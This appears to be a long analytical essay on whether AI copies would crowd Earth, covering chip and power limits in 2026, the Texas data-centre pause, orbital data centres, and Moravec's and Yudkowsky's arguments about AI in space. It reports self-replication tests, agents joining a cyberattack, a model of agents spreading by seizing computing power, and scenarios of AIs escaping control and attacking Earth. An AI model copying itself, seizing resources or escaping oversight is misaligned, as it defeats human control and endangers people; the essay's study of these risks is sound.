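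A frontier could make limits on AI harder to enforce. In Hanson's account of interstellar colonisation, a fast-growing centre can punish colonists who defy it, because its later ships are richer and more advanced. Once growth at the centre slows and the colonists are far enough away, the centre can no longer catch them. Distances within the Solar System are much shorter, so this objection to limits is weaker near Earth. But minds that refused to accept a limit would have a reason to leave first, and could multiply where inspections were rare.

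Hanson opposed sending emulations away. In 1994 he warned against "banning uploads into space, the seas, or the attic" because he thought violence was more likely between groups that lived apart. He wanted emulations to work with ordinary people, trade with them and use the same institutions, so that neither side could attack the other without damaging its own interests. On this view, sending emulations to a frontier might reduce competition for land and electricity but weaken the ties that kept the competition peaceful.

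## AI systems in 2026: what limits copying now

In Hanson's economy, minds multiply until another copy would not earn enough to cover its cost. AI systems in 2026 cannot yet multiply like this, let alone without limit. Anyone who has a model's file can copy it as often as they like, but the copies need chips to run on, and people still decide how many chips there are and, for the most part, what runs on them.

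### A file on a disk and an instance on a chip

A hypothetical model with a trillion one-byte weights would take up a terabyte, which fits on a disk costing about $100. To run the model, chips must hold all of those weights in fast memory. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so each running copy would need 13 of them. Advanced AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *AI chips*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI. Storing a thousand copies would cost about $100,000, while the chips to run each copy separately would cost hundreds of millions.

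One set of chips can serve many users at once, so instances that share the same weights cost much less than this. Sharing doesn't remove the limit, though, because each conversation or task also needs its own memory.

A model can't normally read its own weights, so it can copy itself only if it has access to the file that stores them. The UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models' success rate in its controlled tests of self-replication rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, but it thought models were unlikely to succeed at this in real-world conditions.

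A model without access to its file could try to teach a successor instead of copying itself. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), Hintze tested this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest general language models. The parent model generated text, and a new network with random weights learned to predict that text as the parent would. After training on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the child beat random guessing on standard tests by only about a third as much as its parent did.

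Producing this weak copy took about two days on a chip that costs $100 to $200 to rent for that long. Hintze's best projection has the child leveling off at about 41% of the parent's advantage, although his data would also fit continued improvement. A model's output includes little of the rarer information it contains, so a child trained only on that output tends to miss it. Hintze concludes that large models can't yet reproduce this way affordably.

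A model's file is easy to copy exactly, but exact copies cannot evolve because they have no differences for selection to act on. Hintze also ran populations of tiny models that made small random changes to their weights whenever they copied themselves. At the highest rate of change, most populations died out as errors accumulated, but in twelve, an error disabled the instruction that made the changes. Exact copiers then took over those populations because none of their offspring were broken.

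Today AI systems differ mainly because developers train new versions. Selection still happens, largely through customers and companies choosing which version to run. A model becomes more numerous because people find it useful, whether or not it tends to copy itself.

### How many are running

The available counts of AI agents (instances that carry out tasks with some independence) cover particular projects. Crawley and Tanaka report that OpenAI ran about 10,000 at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The evaluation organisation METR counted about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanging messages during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

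Computing power, Lo and Zhao's measure, is more useful than a count of agents for judging pressure on land and electricity. By January 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

Epoch AI estimates that this stock tripled in 2025. The table compares this growth with Epoch AI's estimates for new chips, OpenAI, and the capacity to run agents.

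| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed stock of AI computing power | 2025 | 3× | 7.6 months |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| OpenAI's computing power | 2024 and 2025 | About 4× | 6 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents | One year, reported in November 2026 | 4.6× | 5.5 months |

The capacity to run agents grew faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold in the same year. Epoch's measure of this capacity accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as calculation speed. The number of instances can therefore grow faster than computing power.

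The computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since then. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, though this may only be a lull between generations of chips. Both rates are faster than the yearly doubling used as an illustration in earlier sections.

But the table shows growth in capacity, K, which the logistic model in the last section held fixed. Demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The AI population is therefore almost always near capacity and grows about as fast as companies install chips and learn to use them better. If some instances moved elsewhere today, customers would quickly use the machines they left.

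That capacity already needs a lot of electricity. An H100 can draw 700 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to account for cooling, networking and everything else in a data centre. At that rate, 15 million H100s would need about 26 gigawatts, compared with New York State's peak demand of about 31. The true figure depends on the mix of chips, and data centres don't always run at full capacity. The International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres, including those that don't run AI, used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts.

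If AI's power demand doubled seven more times from 26 gigawatts, it would nearly equal all the electricity the world now generates. Chips are becoming more efficient, so electricity use grows more slowly than computing power. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power quadrupled. Still, growth near that pace would require building power stations much faster than anyone ever has, so it would have to slow.

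### Who pays for another instance

Adding chips is a business decision, made mostly by a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In the textbook model of competing owners from the last section, five equal owners would run 83% of the copies that could cover their costs. So even an industry this concentrated would not limit copying much, and the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

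Those who pay for AI instances will keep spending only if the instances earn enough. Unlike Hanson's emulations, current systems still fall short of people in much ordinary work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, in November 2026 the organisation tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, on real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of employees. This shortfall limits how many instances are worth running, but only weakly, because the models keep improving and demand already exceeds what the available chips can meet.

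Companies willing to pay also have to find the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia chips made up over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that most of the rest came from Google and Amazon. A shortage at a few suppliers can therefore slow the growth of the whole AI population. Companies also need a site and enough electricity to run the chips, which gives neighbours, regulators and voters a say.

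### The pause in Texas

By August 2026, more than 1,800 projects had asked to connect to the main Texas power grid (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). They requested a total of 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. The highest demand the grid had ever met was 91 gigawatts.

On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to audit all data centres seeking a grid connection and to let none proceed until the audit was finished. Developers had to disclose their expected electricity and water use, their owners, any public subsidies, and how they would deal with noise and traffic, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). The grid operator, ERCOT, postponed its first study of how much power it could allocate to large projects and stopped letting data centres of 75 megawatts or more switch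 on. In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the environmental agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, but that as of 28 November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the state's utility commission a week later. The pause may well outlast the audit, because Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that she had promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passed new laws.

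Companies would have built less than the full 474 gigawatts. The chairman of the utility commission said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it conditionally placed 204 projects in its top tier and excluded 373 others from the study. But the top tier alone came to 66 gigawatts, more than twice the 26 gigawatts estimated above for all the world's AI chips.

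Developers can also get around the pause. It doesn't apply to data centres that generate all their own electricity, for example with gas turbines, or to projects in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region. Developers can also move to another state, although New York began its own year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. If a project moves from Texas to Ohio, Texans have less competition for their electricity and water, but the number of AI instances on Earth stays the same. Some companies may eventually look for sites in orbit, where noise wouldn't disturb residents.

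In October, campaign groups found that some construction permits were still going through despite Abbott's order, and the environmental agency shut down its automated filing system to stop them. Disclosure remains limited. About 95% of the projects in the audit answered ERCOT's questions, but by 3 December only six had indicated that they might let it publish their individual answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

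If the world's AI computing power kept tripling every year, it would have grown by about 44% during the first four months of the pause. Data centres already on the Texas grid could also keep running and replace old chips with better ones. A limit on grid connections caps the electricity that AI can take from the grid, but the number of instances can keep rising. This cap may be enough for people who mainly care about the price and reliability of their power.

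Texas had spent years attracting the industry, with tax breaks worth more than $1 billion a year, but it stopped new grid connections on the day the governor ordered it to. Officials only had to control the connections that large numbers of copies need, without having to find the copies of any model.

### Copies that nobody approved

People would lose some of this control if AI systems could take over computing power by themselves. Crawley and Tanaka model a population of agents that spreads this way. In each period, the population loses a share μ of its members, for example because their owners shut them down. Each agent tries to add others and succeeds with probability q, and each success adds κ agents on average. The change in the number of agents, N, over one period is

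change = N(κq − μ)

The population grows only if the agents' success rate, q, is greater than μ/κ, where μ is the fraction of agents lost in each period and κ is the average number of agents each success adds. If the population loses a tenth of its agents in each period and each success adds half an agent on average, the agents must succeed more than 20% of the time for the population to grow. If they succeed only 10% of the time, it shrinks by 5% in each period.

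If agents work together, a larger group may succeed more often. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time but needs 20% to survive, so it dies out. Each doubling of the group slightly reduces its chance of failure, and a group of about 463 succeeds often enough to keep growing. A company that tested only small groups would wrongly conclude that its agents couldn't spread.

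The numbers in this example are illustrative, and Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that any existing population is near such a threshold. But they point out that OpenAI's published results on cybersecurity-related tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents, compared with the 10,000 it ran on mathematics. They propose that companies increase the number of agents gradually and measure how their abilities change.

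In the model, agents never run short of computers to take over. In reality they would, and owners would notice that someone else was using their machines. Hintze thinks a large current AI model could not spread secretly because running it takes so much hardware, although better chips and algorithms may change this. Much smaller AI models need less hardware, so they could spread more quietly but would also put little pressure on the electricity supply.

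Crawley and Tanaka also count an existing AI system as an addition when other agents recruit it, so the population they count can grow without any new instance starting. Similarly, stealing computing power mostly changes who controls the chips, not how many there are. Such theft could be extremely dangerous for other reasons, but it would make Earth noticeably more crowded only if the agents could also get new chips and power stations built.

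### When people would no longer decide

Companies already let AI systems make some decisions about copying. Developers train some recent models to hand parts of a task to other agents, so one instance can start several more without asking anyone. People still set the budget and buy the hardware. If companies let AI systems make those decisions too, human owners might not know how many instances they had until they were billed. Competition could push companies to do this, since one that waited for human approval might expand more slowly than its rivals.

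An AI system that earned its own money could rent chips without an owner's approval, much as Hanson's emulations borrow to buy hardware. It would still depend on companies willing to rent to it, so governments could regulate those companies or require them to know who their customers are.

More efficient software would make such rules harder to enforce. If a laptop could run a model that now needs 13 expensive chips, the number of instances could increase enormously without new data centres, and inspectors could no longer count on finding them by their electricity use. More efficient software would also reduce demand for land and power, unless companies used the savings to run more instances.

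Automated construction would be the biggest change. Today, growth depends on people who make chips, build power stations and connect data centres to the grid, and there are too few of them to meet demand. If robots could do all this work and also build more robots, the AI population could grow as fast as its factories could multiply. A government could still refuse permits, as Texas did, but other countries' factories would keep multiplying.

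## Data centres in orbit: whether building off Earth reduces building on Earth

Companies have so far put AI chips into orbit only to test them, but SpaceX now has permission to launch enough satellites to carry about 70 million chips. Supporters say orbital data centres would spare Earth's power grids, land and water. That would happen only if companies built them in place of data centres on the ground.

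### What has flown and what is planned

The startup Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100 chip into orbit in November 2025. According to The Next Web, it used the chip to run Gemma, one of Google's language models, and was the first company to train a language model in orbit. It planned to launch its next satellite in October 2026, with 200 kilowatts of power at about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

In the autumn of 2026, Google launched four of its own AI chips on a satellite the size of a refrigerator. Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* reports that the chips have about as much computing power as one server and will be used to answer simple questions for about a year. The satellite is the first orbital test for Project Suncatcher, Google's research programme on data centres in space. In November, Google ordered a launch from Blue Origin for more Suncatcher satellites (Jewett, 2026,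 *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*).

SpaceX has by far the largest plan. On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, approved the company's Starmind constellation of up to a million data-centre satellites. About 17,000 satellites of any kind are in orbit today, and operators sometimes request more than they intend to launch, according to HeadTopics' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center* (2026).

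No Starmind satellite has flown yet. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, expects the first launch in the last quarter of 2027, Inc. Russia (2026) reports. The licence requires one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and the full million by 2040, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026).

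TelecomTV's *Orbital unveils plan to trial space datacentres* describes two smaller companies that are also entering the field. Orbital, a Californian startup, plans to launch its first satellite in April 2027, and EDGX, a Belgian firm, has begun a trial in space.

These companies give similar reasons for building in orbit. Orbital's founder says the grid is holding back AI. SpaceX told the FCC in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that its satellites would reduce the strain on power grids, avoid the need for "vast land-based facilities" and save the water that ordinary data centres use for cooling.

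### Sunlight, heat and repairs

In a suitable orbit, solar panels are in sunlight almost all the time. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they produce more than five times as much electricity as the same area of panels on the ground. Google's figure is up to eight times as much. Each Starmind satellite would still need large panels. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (2026) reports that each satellite's computers would use 175 kilowatts on average and 250 at peak. If the panels turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity, supplying the peak would take about 740 square metres of panels, or nearly three tennis courts.

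The computers turn all of this electricity into heat. In a vacuum there is no air or water to carry the heat away, so the satellite has to radiate it. An ideal radiator gives off

power = σAT⁴

where A is its surface area in square metres, T is its temperature in kelvin, and σ is a constant equal to 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. According to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, each satellite would have 110 square metres of double-sided radiators. If both sides radiate, their surface would have to be at about 70°C to shed the average load and just over 100°C to shed the peak.

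Real radiators would have to be somewhat hotter, because they also absorb heat from the Sun and Earth. The chips would be hotter still, unless the satellite had a heat pump, and chips usually slow down or shut off at around 100°C. The design therefore looks workable for the average load but leaves little margin at the peak. Cooling already limits Google's much smaller satellite, whose chips can run for only about 15 minutes before they have to cool off.

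Radiation seems easier to deal with. Charged particles can cause errors by flipping bits in a chip's memory. Google used a particle accelerator to give its chips the radiation dose of five years in space, and found that restarting them usually cleared the errors. Nvidia has also worked with SpaceX to redesign one of its AI computers for space (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). Nvidia says this machine, which connects 72 of its chips, can tolerate radiation, but it has not published the machine's weight, power use or price.

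Broken chips on a satellite are hard to replace. SpaceX plans to weed out faulty chips before launch and to route work around any that fail later. Independent experts interviewed by CNBC, as summarised by Inc. Russia, object that AI hardware becomes outdated within years and that every upgrade would need another launch. SpaceX expects mass production to let it introduce new chips quickly. Operators on the ground can resell old chips or recover their metals, but chips on a satellite in low orbit eventually burn up with it. This loss of material is a problem for Bardi's argument that AIs would move to space to make the best use of scarce minerals.

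The experts also doubted that satellites could send large amounts of data back to Earth. SpaceX plans to link the satellites by laser and send data to the ground through Starlink, its existing internet network. This should be enough for answering questions, since each answer involves little data, and the SpaceX prospectus gives running models as an example of the work the company would move to orbit. Training the largest models is harder to move because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly.

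### The price of a launch

The prospectus assumes that a tonne of satellite can carry at least 100 kilowatts of computing, so a gigawatt would need at most 10,000 tonnes of satellites. The table shows the cost of launching 10,000 tonnes at three prices. The first two come from the prospectus, and the third is SpaceX's target for Starship, the large reusable rocket it is still testing.

| Launch price | Per kilogram | Per gigawatt of computing |
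|---|---|---|
| Historical average | $18,500 | $185 billion |
| First Falcon 9, 2010 | $2,700 | $27 billion |
| Starship target | $100 | $1 billion |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the full cost of a data centre on the ground at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. Much of that pays for chips, which an orbital data centre also needs. Launching at the 2010 price would therefore make orbital computing much more expensive, while launching at Starship's target price would add only about 2%. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* estimates that launching a cluster on today's Falcon 9 would cost about $74,000 per chip, roughly twice the price of an H100, and notes that Starship has not reached its target price.

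Even if sunlight made electricity in orbit free, the saving over five years would be only about 6% or 7% of what a one-gigawatt data centre costs to build. A gigawatt of electricity for five years costs about $3.5 billion at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industry pays. Launching the data centre would cost less than that if the price fell below $350 per kilogram, but SpaceX would also have to pay for panels and radiators.

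A company that can get a grid connection therefore has little reason to leave Earth for cheaper power. Orbit is more attractive to a company that can't get one or would have to wait years for it. SpaceX argues that orbital computing can "accelerate time to power". If companies go to orbit mainly because they can't build on the ground, they are adding capacity that would not have been built on Earth.

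Musk said in January 2026 that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years, and has since estimated up to five years. His company warned in its prospectus that orbital computing and its other new ventures "may not achieve commercial viability". Amazon, a competitor, told the FCC that launching a million satellites could take centuries. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, replied that Amazon should concentrate on its own launches. The FCC declined to judge whether the plan made commercial sense.

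Launches use some of Earth's energy as fuel, but not enough to cancel the benefit. A full Starship burns roughly 1,100 tonnes of methane. In about two months, 100 tonnes of satellites would supply their computers with as much energy as that methane contains.

### A chip can be in only one place

Unlike software, a chip can't be on Earth and in orbit at the same time. If SpaceX launches a chip that would otherwise have gone to a data centre in Ohio, Ohio has one fewer chip. The chip goes straight from the factory to the rocket, so it is less like an emigrant than like a child born in America who would otherwise have been born in Ireland.

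Replacing that chip also takes longer than copying a file, because someone has to manufacture another one. For hardware, then, refilling depends on how many chips the world can make. It also depends on how many sites on Earth have the land and power to run them:

computing added on Earth = the smaller of (chips made − chips launched) and (sites with power)

All of these can be measured in gigawatts a year. The International Energy Agency expects data centres' average electricity use on Earth to rise from about 55 gigawatts in 2025 to 108 in 2030, according to Live Trading News' conversion of its figures, or by just over 10 gigawatts a year. These figures include data centres that don't run AI, and AI may well grow faster than the forecast.

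SpaceX aims to add 100 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in orbit each year. This would require launching about a million tonnes a year, or 27 flights a day if each Starship carried 100 tonnes. A more credible upper limit for the early 2030s is 5 gigawatts a year. That would still take 500 Starship flights a year, which would together carry almost seven times as much as SpaceX had launched in total up to March 2026. At this rate, SpaceX would need three and a half years to launch the 100,000 satellites its licence requires by 2035.

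The table shows how launching 5 gigawatts of chips a year would affect building on Earth. In every row, building on Earth would have added 10 gigawatts if no data centres were launched into orbit.

| What is scarce | Chips made each year | Sites with power on Earth | Added on Earth with orbit | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10 GW | 15 GW | 5 GW | 5 GW |
| Sites, slightly | 12 GW | 10 GW | 7 GW | 3 GW |
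| Sites, severely | 15 GW | 10 GW | 10 GW | None |

If chips are scarce, every chip launched is one fewer on Earth, and data centre growth on the ground falls by half. If sites are severely scarce, the launched chips could not have been installed on Earth. The world then adds 15 gigawatts instead of 10, and data centres draw as much from the grid as they would have without the launches.

The first row is the best case for relief, but it is also where companies have the least reason to launch anything. If there are more sites on Earth than chips to fill them, a company can install its chips on the ground. It would pay for a rocket only if computing in orbit were cheaper or better. When sites are scarce, orbit is worth paying for even if it costs more, but then it may bring no relief.

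### Whether chips or sites are scarce

Sites and chips both seem to be scarce in 2026. The SpaceX prospectus names chip manufacturing, data centres and power generation as the main limits on AI's growth. The long queue for grid connections in Texas is evidence that sites are scarce, and the high demand for Nvidia's products suggests that chips are too. SpaceX has decided to use only Nvidia chips in its Starmind satellites, so in the next few years they would compete with data centres on the ground for the same chips. Some of the first satellites could therefore reduce building on Earth.

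Sending chips to orbit would probably reduce building on Earth only temporarily, because chip production isn't fixed. Demand from orbit would give chipmakers a reason to build more factories. SpaceX is already planning its own with Tesla and Intel, in a project called Terafab, partly to avoid a shortage as orbital computing grows. The long-term goal is to make a terawatt of computing hardware a year, ten times as much as SpaceX hopes to launch. If the project succeeded, putting chips in orbit would no longer leave fewer for data centres on the ground, and the spare chips could go to sites in places such as Ohio.

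New chip factories take years to build, and Terafab may never meet its goal. SpaceWar reports that it would have to catch up by five or six generations of manufacturing technology. Chips could therefore stay scarce for much of the 2030s, in which case building in orbit would reduce building on Earth for longer.

No company appears to have cut its plans on Earth because of its plans for orbit. SpaceX's prospectus lists growth in its "terrestrial power and AI compute infrastructure" among its strategies, alongside orbital computing. The company's AI business spent $7.7 billion on capital investments in the first three months of 2026, compared with $12.7 billion in all of 2025. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use its data centres on the ground, though either company can end the agreement early.

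This is only weak evidence that orbit won't replace anything, since no company would cancel a data centre because of satellites that don't exist yet. A better test would be whether developers withdraw requests for grid connections, and send chips they had already ordered into orbit instead, once launches begin in large numbers. But the projects in the top tier of the Texas queue alone asked for 66 gigawatts, which would take 13 years to launch at 5 gigawatts a year.

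### If orbit became cheaper than Earth

Data centres in orbit are most likely to reduce building on Earth if they become so cheap that companies prefer them even when they could build on the ground. They would then lower the price that data centres on Earth could charge, much as American grain lowered rents on European farmland. Existing data centres would keep running as long as they earned more than their electricity and upkeep cost, but fewer new ones would be worth building.

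Rockets would also have to carry most of the world's new chips. If companies could launch only 5 gigawatts of chips a year, they would still install the rest on Earth, however cheap orbit was. At SpaceX's goal of 100 gigawatts a year, rockets could carry every chip in the table's examples, and the number of data centres on Earth might stop growing. But cheaper computing would also create new demand, some of it possibly for data centres close to their users.

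So many satellites would put other pressures on people on Earth. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that the American Astronomical Society, which fears for observations of the night sky, was among those who asked the FCC to reject Starmind. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, warned that crowded orbits could lead to collisions, including with crewed spacecraft. SpaceX had already told the FCC, in response to Amazon's objections about crowding, that its satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up. It also told the FCC that it aims to make them barely visible even in the darkest skies.

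The satellites would also have to come down. If each lasted five years and SpaceX kept a million in orbit, about 550 would burn up in the atmosphere every day. SpaceX cites earlier decisions in which the FCC found no significant harm from this, but those concerned far smaller constellations. The company says it will start with fewer satellites and measure the effects before launching more. The FCC has not yet approved the company's plan for avoiding debris from satellites above 600 kilometres.

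SpaceX's longer-term plans could end any relief that building in orbit brings to Earth. The company hopes to manufacture on the Moon, and Musk has talked about factories there that would launch satellites without rockets. This would make growth in space much cheaper, but once chips are made there too, that growth would no longer take any from Earth. Hardware could then spread into space as software does, without reducing the amount on Earth.

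Building in orbit could still help if governments limited building on Earth. New Atlas compares Starmind to moving a factory out of town to avoid the zoning rules. Such a move helps the town as long as the rules stop anyone from building another factory on the old site. If Texas permanently capped the electricity that data centres could use, for example, the cap would keep electricity available for households, and companies that could build in orbit would lose less from it and might oppose it less.

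## Proposals to give AIs space and keep Earth for humans

A home limit is a rule or agreement that caps how many AI instances may run on Earth or what resources they may use there. A permanent cap on the electricity that data centres may use in Texas would be a small example. The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed something similar for the whole planet. His essay *The Age of Robots* (1993) describes the arrangement in detail.

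In the essay, Moravec expected robots to do nearly all productive work by about 2050, and taxes on automated companies to pay everyone a pension from birth. Only humans would vote, mainly to protect those pensions. Each company's software would contain laws that shaped its goals so that it had no motive to cheat. If a company went wrong anyway, "police" clauses would lead the others to withhold their services or stop it by force. Anti-trust rules would split up any company that grew too large.

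High taxes would discourage large or dangerous facilities on Earth, but companies would need huge research projects to keep their customers. So they would move much of this work into space, where a small "seed" on an asteroid could grow into a facility of almost any size. The Moon might be off limits, especially to companies that would change how it looks.

People who wanted to become machines would have to leave too. Moravec would let people on Earth improve their health, strength and intelligence within broad human bounds. Anyone who wanted more would give up the pension, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money for a comfortable home in space.

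He added that voters might let one copy of an emigrant stay behind, with its mind altered so that it preferred staying. This would offset the departure. If voters allowed this more than once, the copy could later ask to leave too, collect a second payment and leave another copy in its place.

Tipler and Schmidhuber predicted that AIs would go to space because they preferred it. In Moravec's plan, taxes and laws keep Earth uncrowded whatever the AIs prefer, and access to space makes those rules easier to live with. But he expected small self-governing "tribes" to receive the taxes, and he saw that a tribe would drive its companies away if it taxed them too much. Some might go to space, but others might move to a neighboring tribe. The plan would therefore work only if every tribe charged a minimum tax.

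### Why Moravec expected trouble from space

A research station on an asteroid would obey Earth's laws as long as it belonged to a company on Earth. If the company failed, nobody would supervise the station. Its built-in laws would rarely apply so far from humans, and it would keep redesigning itself without direction from voters. Charles Platt's *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* profile of Moravec, quotes him describing the result as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

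With fewer rules and more competition, the economy in space would grow faster than the one on Earth. Moravec gave no growth rates, but if the space economy started at a thousandth of the size of Earth's and doubled every year, while Earth's grew by 3% a year, the two would be equal after about ten years. Ten years later, the space economy would be about a thousand times larger. Moravec suggested extending the police clauses into a planetary defence, but companies on Earth would have to pay for it from the slower-growing economy.

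The frontier would also run out. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Moravec observed that as robots spread, a smaller and smaller fraction of their territory is undeveloped, as in von Hoerner's expanding sphere, where new planets become available only at the edge. Most robots would then have to compete for matter that someone already held. Moravec told Platt that machines in space would use up the nearby materials and sunlight and then expand towards Earth, and that he didn't think humanity would last long.

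Platt objected that the whole system of controls seemed unstable, and Moravec agreed. He wrote in a preview of *Robot* that "tame" superintelligences could support people "for a while", but that the future belonged to the "wild" ones. This didn't trouble him, because he regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children. Keeping Earth human permanently would require a stronger arrangement than his, which offered people only a comfortable retirement.

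Even the period of peace is uncertain. In a 1997 mailing-list post, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Hal Finney took Moravec to mean that AIs in space would leave Earth alone for some time while their abilities matured. Finney contrasted this with the view of AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who expected war much sooner. In de Garis's scenario, people who want to build superhuman AIs take refuge in space, their opponents on Earth pursue them to destroy the project, and the builders arm themselves as fast as they can.

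### A little sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, rejected the idea that Earth will be safe without any such arrangement because space is so large in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He was answering "effective accelerationists", who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible.

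Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius r at a distance d. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so Earth's share of its light is the area of the disc divided by the area of a sphere of radius d:

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

If AIs surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would reduce the energy they collect by only about one part in 2.2 billion.

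Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. That is about the same share of his wealth as Earth's sunlight is of the sun's output. Arnault could easily afford it, but he doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks. Yudkowsky's point is that giving depends almost entirely on wanting to. An AI that didn't care about people would be slightly worse off for leaving the gap and would get nothing in return.

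He doesn't think all AIs would be content with less. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. This resembles Hanson's point that minds that refuse to copy themselves leave the work to minds that agree to.

The argument in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* is sound, but it covers only superintelligences that "don't care about you". One commenter in the LessWrong discussion quoted this conclusion and agreed with it. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether AIs would care about humans at all, or would have some other reason to leave Earth alone.

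### Slight concern, trade and fear

The size of space does matter if AIs care even very slightly about people, because a tiny share of the energy there could be enough to support everyone. Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, roughly 9,000 times as much power as humanity uses. If an AI controlled all of that sunlight and nothing else, and spent a millionth of it on people, they would get 174 gigawatts, which is less than the 800 gigawatts that eight billion human bodies need. If it controlled the Sun's whole output, a millionth would be about 2,200 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

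Yudkowsky asks why the Solar System would need to be large if AIs cared about people, since the 800 gigawatts needed to keep people alive is a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. His question is fair if the aim is only to keep people alive, but people also want forests, farms and open sky, and an AI confined to Earth would have to give up much more to preserve those.

AIs that cared slightly about humans might still not leave Earth to them. Moravec thought the machines would be interested in humans as their ancestors, but he told Platt that they could satisfy this interest by simulating human society in detail, with very little effort. They could run such simulations after taking Earth. For concern to protect Earth, every AI able to reach it would also have to care, unless those that did were strong enough to stop the rest.

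Earth's share of the available power is tiny only once the collectors around the Sun exist. If AIs had as much power in space as on Earth, they would give up half of what they could have by leaving Earth alone. Slight concern for people is therefore least likely to protect them at the beginning, when AIs need Earth's factories and power stations to get into space.

Trade is another possible reason to spare Earth. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Trade cuts the more productive country's working time from 26 hours to 25, and the other's from 50 to 45.

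Both countries do better than they would without trade. But the stronger one might save more than an hour by taking the other's land, and Ricardo's calculation leaves out that option. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans often gained more from Native Americans' land than they could have from buying what its owners produced. Trade would protect people only if they could offer AIs something worth more than whatever the AIs could make with Earth's land and sunlight. In Moravec's plan, companies serve human customers because the law and their own software require them to respect human property, so the trade can't replace those rules.

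In theory, fear of conflict seems a stronger reason for an AI to leave Earth alone. An AI that expected to control the rest of the Sun's output could lose about 2.2 billion times as much as it could gain from Earth's sunlight. If attacking Earth carried even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, the expected loss would be more than twice the gain.

But leaving people alone is also risky, because they might build a rival AI or attack installations in space, and the chance of that is surely more than one in a billion. The same calculation could favour attacking first, as the builders in de Garis's scenario might decide to do. Fear protects Earth only if people can do enough damage to deter an attack without seeming likely to attack first.

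### A ceiling on Earth's prices

The best argument for giving AIs space relies on prices and doesn't require kindness or fear. If a company can get something in space for a certain price, delivery included, it won't pay more for the same thing on Earth. The cost of using space therefore limits what AIs will bid for Earth's resources.

In a made-up example, companies will pay up to 20 cents for a kilowatt-hour of electricity to run AI. Electricity on Earth costs 6 cents when AI uses none, and the price rises by 1 cent for every 100 gigawatts that AI uses. Computing in space costs as much as it would on Earth with electricity at 12 cents, and companies can build as much there as they like. The table also shows what happens if governments limit AI on Earth to 200 gigawatts.

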